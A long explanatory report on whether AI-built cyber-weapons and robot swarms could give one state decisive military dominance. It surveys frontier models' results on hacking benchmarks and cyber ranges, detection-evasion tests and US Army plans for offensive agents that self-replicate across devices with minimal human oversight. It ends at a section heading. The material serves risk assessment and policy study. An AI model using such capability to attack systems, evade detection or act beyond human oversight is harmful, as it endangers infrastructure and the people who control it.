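# Cyber-weapons and robot soldiers as a military route to dominance through AI

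## What the route is and the terms it uses

Some strategists and AI researchers argue that a state with a large enough lead in artificial intelligence could turn it into military dominance over every other state. Two kinds of weapon recur in their accounts: software that breaks into an opponent's computer systems and disables them, and a force of armed robots, mostly drones, that fight with little or no human direction. The argument developed around the prospect of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, though parts of it apply to weaker systems. In March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI able to outperform humans might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon."

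### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and describes it as a sequence. AI systems take over most AI research. The leading developer's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small head start keeps growing. The leader uses the same systems to develop weapons that no rival can match. It then uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI program, which makes its lead permanent. The sequence assumes that developers can keep such systems under control.

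The military part of the sequence depends on AI speeding up weapons development. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, each year of lead is worth about ten years of weapons technology. A lead of two or three years would then equal the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner estimates separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

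The multiplication applies to designs, and a lead in designs becomes a lead on the battlefield only if factories build the new weapons and troops learn to use them while the lead lasts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this as a standard objection, since brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production. Practitioners seem to agree. Senior security officials interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with a jaw wired shut. Aschenbrenner answers that AI will also automate labor, so that robot factories multiply and turn out drones by the billion. The case for a battlefield lead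 therefore depends on a second large claim, about industry.

The route also requires a lead over rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that military advantage is relative. If AI improves weapons gradually, other states run their own projects and keep rough parity, so the leader needs an abrupt jump. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are skeptical that one will come, because progress may arrive in many steps, none of them decisive, and a rival can catch up by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up an AI system. Aschenbrenner also worries about theft. He wrote in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and would probably match them unless they improved their security very soon.

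In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual reason to think a lead would last, which is that each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. On this view, countermeasures will not help a state that lacks comparable AI, because its drones and cyber-defenses will both be worse. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats the same question for economies and separates temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. The military argument depends on either a self-reinforcing advantage or a leader willing to use force before a temporary lead runs out.

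### Decisive strategic advantage

The goal of the sequence is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could defeat or coerce all rivals and keep them from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable complete world domination. Bostrom was writing about the first project to build a superintelligent machine, and later authors applied the idea to states. Some use stricter definitions. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a version in which the holder gets its way across all levers of power and can "sustain that position indefinitely."

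A state would not meet these very high standards if it could sink every rival navy but would lose several cities to nuclear retaliation for doing so. Patell and Guest consider it "not at all clear" that anyone could meet them.

Accounts of how AI could bring military dominance give cyber-weapons and drones different roles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. The paper places next-generation drones at the lower level, along with a cyber-weapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. It links the higher level to other inventions, such as sensors that reveal submarines.

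Aschenbrenner expects more from the same weapons. He argues that superhuman hacking could shut down older militaries after a lead of only months, and that millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines to sabotage nuclear forces. Amodei writes that a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, directed by powerful AI, "could be an unbeatable army." So the best-known advocates disagree on whether robots and cyber-weapons would be enough without a further breakthrough. None of these passages contains an estimate of what such a force would cost or how long it would take to build.

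### Three things people mean by dominance

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "dominance". It can mean ordinary military superiority, the ability to beat a particular opponent in a particular war, or it can mean a decisive strategic advantage, which is lasting superiority over all rival states at once. Aschenbrenner's main example, the Gulf War, illustrates the first meaning well. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, and victory gave Washington no power over Moscow or Beijing. China's generals studied the war and spent the next decades rebuilding their forces in response. The example supports the claim that a technological gap can decide a battle, but it falls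 well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

Dominance can also mean a small group's control over its own country. Amodei's drone swarm could suppress dissent by following every citizen around, and his main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button." Aschenbrenner describes a robotic army and police force, programmed for perfect obedience, that would end a dictator's fear of coups and uprisings. This sort of dominance is easier to reach because civilians have no air force or frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day), and a government can overpower them without outrunning foreign rivals. Amodei notes that several powers might hold one another in check while each represses its own people. Arguments that no state could conquer the world with robots therefore don't rule out a ruler using them at home.

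### Cyber-weapons and AI agents

A cyber-weapon is software for disrupting, damaging or taking over an opponent's computer systems, together with the access that software depends on. It usually starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is the code that uses the flaw.

In one well-documented case, the US National Security Agency found a flaw in the part of Microsoft's Windows that shares files between computers. It wrote an exploit, EternalBlue, that could run an attacker's program on a distant machine. Until Microsoft learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day vulnerability, meaning one unknown to those who could fix it. The agency then lost control of the exploit, and Microsoft released a repair in March 2017. That June, according to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue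 in NotPetya, a program that wrecked data across Ukrainian companies and ministries and spread around the world. Many computers still lacked the repair, so attackers could exploit the flaw even though it was no longer secret. Hendrycks and colleagues call the delay in installing repairs "patch lag" and consider it a particular weakness of critical infrastructure, where systems often cannot stop for an update.

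An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, without instruction at each one. When asked about a flaw in a web server, a chatbot replies with text. An agent that is given the server's address and a goal, such as copying a certain file, scans the machine, runs an exploit, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again.

### Robot soldiers and degrees of autonomy

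A robot soldier is a machine that does a soldier's work, whether it is armed or plays a supporting role. The term covers drones, ground vehicles, legged robots and humanoids, and most of the machines now in use look nothing like a soldier. One example is the tracked carts that carry ammunition to trenches in Ukraine and bring back the wounded. A swarm is a set of robots that coordinate with one another and that a commander directs as one unit, so a hundred drones with separate pilots are not a swarm.

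The human share of the work varies a great deal:

- With remote control, a person makes every decision. A Ukrainian pilot watches through the camera of a small drone and steers it into a truck.
- With human approval of each attack, software does part of the job but a person chooses the target. The operator marks a tank on a screen, and the drone flies the last stretch without help, even if jamming cuts the radio link.
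- With human supervision, the machine selects targets and fires while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships can work this way against missiles that arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst.
- With full autonomy, nobody steps in after launch. Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives onto it.

The Harpy dates from the last century and runs simple software. Even a machine this crude can be fully autonomous, because full autonomy depends on whether a human makes the decisions.

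Official definitions are slightly different. When the Department of Defense first issued its definition in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists quoted it as saying that an autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." The Phalanx can do that too, even with a sailor watching. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that diplomats have no agreed definition, and a 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The American definition may change soon. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. CSIS wants the definition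 to cover the whole "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it, because the software that links those steps may matter more than any single drone.

### From teletanks to AI agents

Remote-controlled weapons were already in use in the Winter War of 1939–40, when the Soviet Union sent teletanks against Finland. These were uncrewed tanks steered by radio from a second tank. Germany's Goliath, which entered service in 1942, was a low tracked mine on a long cable. A soldier drove it up to a tank or bunker and detonated it, but cutting the cable disabled it. Operators of both machines had to stay close and could see little. Satellite links and better cameras removed those limits, and in 2001 an American Predator drone fired missiles in Afghanistan while its crew sat on another continent. The war in Ukraine then made armed drones cheap and numerous, though Amodei observed in January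 2026 that they were not yet fully autonomous. Armed forces are now reorganizing around such machines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that officials had set deadlines for a new American command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

The landmark cyber-weapon is Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that security researchers discovered in 2010. By most accounts, the United States and Israel wrote it to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so nobody could steer the program once it was inside. Stuxnet had to recognize its target, change the speed of the centrifuges and show the staff normal readings without outside instructions, so in that sense it was also an autonomous weapon. But it followed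 a script that human experts had prepared through long study of one plant. AI agents might not need such a script. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems attacked and patched one another's software with no human help. General-purpose language models can now look for flaws in ordinary software.

### What has to be true

The route leads to a decisive strategic advantage only if all of these hold:

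1. AI does enough of the skilled work, on exploits and on robots, to produce weapons far better or far sooner than people could.
2. The weapons win. Break-ins have to cripple armed forces for long enough to matter, and robots have to beat troops who are ready for them.
3. A government chooses to build the weapons, and fields them in large numbers while it is still ahead.
4. Rivals fail to catch up, then or later, through research, theft or cheap countermeasures.
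5. Neither nuclear retaliation nor sabotage of the leader's AI projects stops it.
6. The leader keeps command of the force, both from the machines and from anyone at home who might seize them.

The chance that every condition holds falls quickly as the number of conditions grows. If each of the six had an independent four-in-five chance of holding, all six would hold about one time in four. But the conditions are surely not independent. An AI that can design a superior drone can probably also help run the drone factory and guard the laboratory's secrets. Meeting one condition therefore makes meeting the next more likely, and simply multiplying the separate chances would give too low a figure.

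A war could also start without every item on the list. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that governments could enter an all-out race because they believe the first state to reach advanced AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Patell and Guest fear that a rival with the same belief might attack first. Both dangers come from this belief, which could be wrong.

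## How a cyber-weapon is made and how much of the work AI can do

Breaking into a defended network and doing damage there takes several skills, and few people have all of them. Some specialists only find flaws, while others write exploits, run the intrusion, or study the machinery the attack is meant to stop. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, writes in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a full operation can take an expert weeks or months of guided work.

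The supply of human experts limits how many attacks a state can run at once. AI would remove that limit only if it could handle nearly every stage, because any stage it could not handle would still have to wait for an expert. Early tests gave little idea of whether it could. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) complained in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that evaluations were ad hoc and ignored the phases of an attack. The evidence has since improved, but it is still much better for the middle of an operation than for its beginning and end.

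### Choosing a target

An operation starts from a military aim, such as blinding an air-defense network for one night. Planners work out which computers the aim depends on, who built and maintains them, and what else would stop working if they failed. Much of this is ordinary espionage, because diagrams of a foreign command system are not on the public internet and somebody has to steal them or persuade an insider to hand them over.

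AI can help sort the intelligence that spies collect, but published tests barely measure this stage because the evaluators usually choose the target and state the goal. A model that can break into any company its user names may still be unable to identify which of a thousand military networks will matter on the first day of a war.

### Finding a flaw

Human researchers look for flaws in a program by reading its source code when they can get it. Otherwise, they reconstruct how the program works from the finished product, or feed it strange inputs until it breaks. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the government was using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*.

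AI has probably replaced more human labor in finding vulnerabilities than in any other step of making a cyber-weapon. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents searched 15 open-source software projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while agents that shared information found 266 but used about four times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In tests by the security firm XBOW, the share of vulnerabilities that OpenAI's models missed fell from 40 percent with GPT-5 to 10 percent with the later GPT-5.5.

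*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports that frontier models still miss hidden ways into a system and that their results vary a lot between runs.

### Writing an exploit

An exploit has to work on the exact version of the program that the target runs and get past the protections in modern systems. It also has to be reliable, because an exploit that usually just crashes the target reveals the attack. Johnson reports that in XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, was excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them.

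Newer models are better at this work. In one set of tests for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 226 challenges on real, commercially available software and hardware. Each challenge had a goal that the testers could verify, and nobody had planted any flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Average success in Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
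|---|---|---|
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular predicted the difficulty levels in advance, but below Elite they were a poor guide to the models' performance, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The difficulty of a challenge for a model evidently differs somewhat from its difficulty for a human expert.

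During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system and another that let it run its own code inside a common web browser. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so a real attack would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox.

AI models may score higher on some exploit tests because they already know the old flaws being tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a public test called ExploitBench and 39 percent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score matters more to a military planner, who wants weapons that nobody has seen before.

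OpenAI nevertheless puts the model in "Critical," its highest risk category for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists two ways for a model to reach this threshold. It can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that the model qualifies, and refers to "many well-protected systems." Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to "fully hardened targets." The two statements may be compatible if "hardened" covers a range. A bid for military dominance would have to succeed against the most hardened targets. Irregular's Elite challenges are the nearest public test of that ability, and no model in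 Irregular's comparison has solved one.

### Getting in

Intruders seldom need sophisticated methods to gain initial access. A stolen password, a gullible employee or an unpatched machine connected to the internet is often enough. AI does this routine work quite well. When models from four developers reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Criminals are using AI too. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, though none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

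The best comparison of AI agents with people comes from a live university network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten human professionals and several AI agents look for ways to break in. Their own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It raised more false alarms than the professionals did and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen.

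A university network is easy to get into because thousands of strangers use it every day, but many military networks have no connection to the internet. Stuxnet had to reach a network that was cut off in this way, most likely on a removable drive that somebody carried into the plant, and a state with superb AI would still need a person to do that.

### Moving through the network

The first machine an intruder controls is usually unimportant. Human operators map the network around it, collect passwords and work their way toward the machine they want. This takes patience and a good memory, since a detail from the first hour may matter on the third day. Language models used to be bad at this. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

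The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built cyber ranges to measure this stage. The best known is "The Last Ones," a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.

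In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI noted then that such a network was "small, weakly defended and vulnerable." A month later, AISI tested a newer saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished 6 of 10 attempts.

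Luck could account for some of the apparent gain, because each success rate comes from only ten attempts. With 3 successes in 10, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. With 6 in 10, it runs from about 26 to 88 percent, so the two intervals overlap widely. GPT-5.5 is a smaller example of the same problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives it 2 completions in 10, and AISI's later report gives it 3.

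AISI spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. Unlike the earlier ranges, which contained a path for the attacker to discover, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models in the title solved it in every run they completed, too consistently for luck to explain, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

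GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy, the hardest cyber test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in 12 runs out of 12, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents' goal was to take control of a fictional company's research systems, and they received no other guidance. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer."

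*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats about the result. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off. It also disabled one family of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. The result shows that AI can now carry out a long intrusion against competent but unattended defenses, which is much more than it could do in April, but it doesn't show that AI can do the same against a defense ministry.

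### Why small gains per step matter so much

Simple arithmetic helps explain how results can jump from occasional success to near certainty within months. Suppose every step in The Last Ones is equally hard, success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, and a single failure ends the run. If the chance of success at each step is *p*, the chance of completing all 32 is *p*³². For a completion rate of 3 in 10, *p* must be about 0.963.

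| Runs completed | Implied reliability per step | Failures per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93.1% | 69 |
| 3 in 10 | 96.3% | 37 |
| 6 in 10 | 98.4% | 16 |
| 9 in 10 | 99.7% | 3 |

Raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points therefore doubles the number of completed attacks. Longer attacks are still likely to fail. With a 98.4 percent success rate per step, an attack of 100 steps would succeed only about one time in five.

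Real attacks don't satisfy the assumptions, because some steps are much harder than others and models tend to get stuck at those. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with a stronger American one up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. If all steps were equally hard and independent, a model with that completion rate would average about 18. Its failures seem to have clustered toward the end, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

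The steps also affect one another. An agent that misreads the network early on will make mistakes later as a result, while a password it finds on one machine may open several others. An agent can often retry a failed step, so its reliability depends partly on how many tokens it can use. AISI finds that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

Whole attacks may not be independent of one another either. If they were, an attacker with a 3-in-10 chance of success could try ten times and succeed at least once in about 97 percent of cases. But copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a defense that stops one copy may stop them all. Johnson reports that Anthropic's researchers found that agents often act alike where different people would try different things.

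### Staying hidden

Skilled human intruders put much of their effort into avoiding detection. They imitate normal traffic, work slowly, and give up a promising route if it might set off an alarm. A military operation may need to stay hidden for years, because an attacker who wants to disable a network on the day war breaks out has to be inside it beforehand.

AI has improved least at evasion. In Irregular's short evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, even though Astra was far better at almost everything else. *AgentCyberRange* found that models could alter their malicious code to get past the defenses on a single machine, but left warning signs when defenders put them under pressure.

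The reason this skill lags is unclear. The tests may reward speed. The Last Ones has no penalty for triggering an alert, so a noisy attack scores as well as a quiet one. Developers may also have had little reason to train for stealth. Either way, the weakness could be temporary, and it would be unwise to assume it will last because one model showed no improvement over the previous one.

### Causing the effect

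Wiping the disks of office computers is fairly easy once an attacker controls the network. Making a physical system fail at a chosen moment is much harder, because the attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the software. That is why the attackers behind Stuxnet had to study a single plant for so long.

AISI's "Cooling Tower" range tests a small version of this, a seven-step attack on industrial control equipment. In May 2026, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview became the first model to solve it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By the per-step calculation above, that model would be 98.4 percent reliable per step on The Last Ones but 84 percent on Cooling Tower, presumably because its steps are harder or bigger.

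The simulated plant has no engineers who might notice something odd and switch to manual control, and the model can take its time examining the plant from inside. Even so, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a statement from November, warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Attacking a power company would achieve far less than disabling a rival's armed forces all at once, but it needs many of the same skills.

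### How fast the models are improving

AISI also tracks progress by measuring what it calls a model's time horizon. The institute gives models short, self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 and the later one by nearly 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, because it had too few long tasks. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, the longest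 takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, so the results understate what the models can do. The February estimate of the doubling time doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI's ability to write software, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

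The Zero Energy result came too late for these estimates, and AISI does not use its ranges to calculate horizons. But the result gives little sign of a slowdown, since one model solved the range every time and a recent predecessor from the same company never did.

### How much skill the attacker still needs

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at RAND in which AI seemed to give attackers little help. The 157 participants, who had different levels of skill, attempted hacking challenges. Half could consult leading AI chatbots from 2025, and the others worked without AI. On complete attacks, the differences between the groups were mostly small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised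 the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Half of the people with AI access found that the model sometimes refused to answer, which also got in their way.

RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, using models available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers included no real knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a program froze.

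The follow-up used newer models and had them act for themselves instead of advising a person, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. But the results suggest that the trial mainly measured how well beginners can follow a chatbot's advice, and that agents have made that question less important.

AI lets a great power run many more operations than it has experts for. This matters more to it than turning novices into hackers, since it already employs experts. But the extra operations would do little to secure dominance if every rival could do the same, so the size of the lead over rivals matters at least as much as the skill of the models.

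### How long a lead lasts

The best public evidence on the lead comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI compared them with closed models of similar ability and counted the months between release dates. The open models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on the ranges.

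They are also cheap. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which got less far. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, told Johnson that users can afford to give cheaper models more time, and that the extra time sometimes lets them overtake the frontier models.

A joint British and American evaluation in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. It scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that no model had completed before April, in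 one of ten attempts, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

The lag was about three months by one measure and clearly longer by another, which concerns the skill that matters most for new weapons. These figures compare release dates, but a laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a government may get access early, so the real gap between two states could be wider or narrower. Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of months might be enough to disable older militaries. A gap of this size would provide such a lead, but the leader would have to attack during those months. If it waited a year to perfect its weapons, its rivals might be able to download something equivalent.

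### What the tests leave out

None of AISI's ranges has people defending it. Zero Energy had automatic protection on each machine, but no human or AI to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. To see how much defenders could matter, suppose a model finishes The Last Ones 6 times in 10 without them, and each step carries a 2 percent risk of alerting a defender who ends the attack. The chance of getting through 32 steps undetected is then about 52 percent, and the completion rate falls to roughly 3 in 10. The 2 percent figure is invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real risk. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and AISI is working on them. Repeated attempts would also be less useful against a live network, because a failed attack warns the people who run it.

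The other large omission is military equipment. Models have learned from enormous amounts of public writing about Windows, web servers and open-source programs. Much less is available about the software in a foreign radar or missile battery, and an attacker may never get a copy to practice on. XBOW's results suggest that lacking a copy would be a real handicap. The models it tested depended more on probing the running software than on seeing its source code, and even Mythos Preview did much worse without live access. However, military systems also contain plenty of commercial software, and a headquarters that runs on Windows is exposed to the same flaws as other Windows users.

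The tests also leave out some of the resources a state could use in an attack. Zorz notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve on the Zero Energy results. An intelligence agency would have all of these, along with stolen documents and agents on the ground. Published results may well understate what a government can do to an ordinary company and overstate what it can do to another government's best-protected systems.

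### The same tools in the hands of defenders

A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test version of its own cloud platform, and fixed several real ones. A state that stockpiles zero-days loses a weapon each time someone else finds and repairs one of those flaws, and it may not learn of the loss until the weapon fails. As AI speeds up discovery, such a stockpile stays useful for less time.

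Martin reported that by September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to favor attackers for now, because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's server, but a defender whose agent does the same has caused the kind of outage the agent was meant to prevent. Cautious managers therefore keep a human in charge, which slows the work.

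A patch protects only the systems on which it is installed. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations to reassess their risks, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Few armed forces could patch a warship or an air-defense battery that quickly, because they have to test each change for safety first and the equipment may be at sea or in use. AI could therefore make commercial software much harder to attack while old flaws in military systems remain exploitable for years by attackers who can reach them.

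## What armed forces are building for cyber-attack and what such attacks achieve in war

Tests on cyber ranges measure whether a model can break into a network, but not whether armed forces will use that ability or whether it would help them win a war. Public evidence about military programs comes mostly from the United States and from the victims of Chinese hacking. The record of destructive attacks goes back about fifteen years, and nearly all of it predates AI agents. The attackers usually achieved less than they seem to have hoped.

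### American programs

The most openly offensive project is ECHOTRIBBLE, which US Army Cyber Command runs mainly for offensive missions. The command defends the Army's networks and also hacks military targets. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes documents that the command circulated to possible contractors. They describe AI agents that find their own way through a network and "neutralize" targets there, which can mean disabling a target completely or temporarily, or deleting it.

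The command's partner, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, has put part of the plan online. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a page that requires the agents to work "with minimal human oversight," including in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In one example from the slides, the software starts on a laptop, detects the Apple and Windows devices on its network, and produces a version of itself to run on each. Companies submitted 65 white papers, and the organizers picked one bid on October 8. The slides list a prototype for around November 23, about six months after work starts, but the winner had no contract yet in October, so the date has probably slipped.

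For now, the Army's own AI agents work under close supervision. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April with about a dozen people, and the task force has planned a complete Cyber Protection Team made up of agents (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Such teams defend military networks. The agents train in a closed test environment, then do narrow jobs on the Army's real network while people check their work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in August that it had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk" (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force*). By October, a board was deciding which tasks an agent might do alone, and Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI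 equilibrium*). He has also said the command means to reduce the guardrails step by step (Lawrence, 2026).

US Cyber Command, which directs hacking for all the military services, is seeking much more money for AI, but the amount is still a small part of military cyber spending. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. The Pentagon's request for all its cyber activities in fiscal 2026 was about $15 billion. The budget documents stress sorting data and spotting malicious activity, which is largely defensive work. Classified programs may be much bigger.

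### Chinese, Russian and Israeli operations

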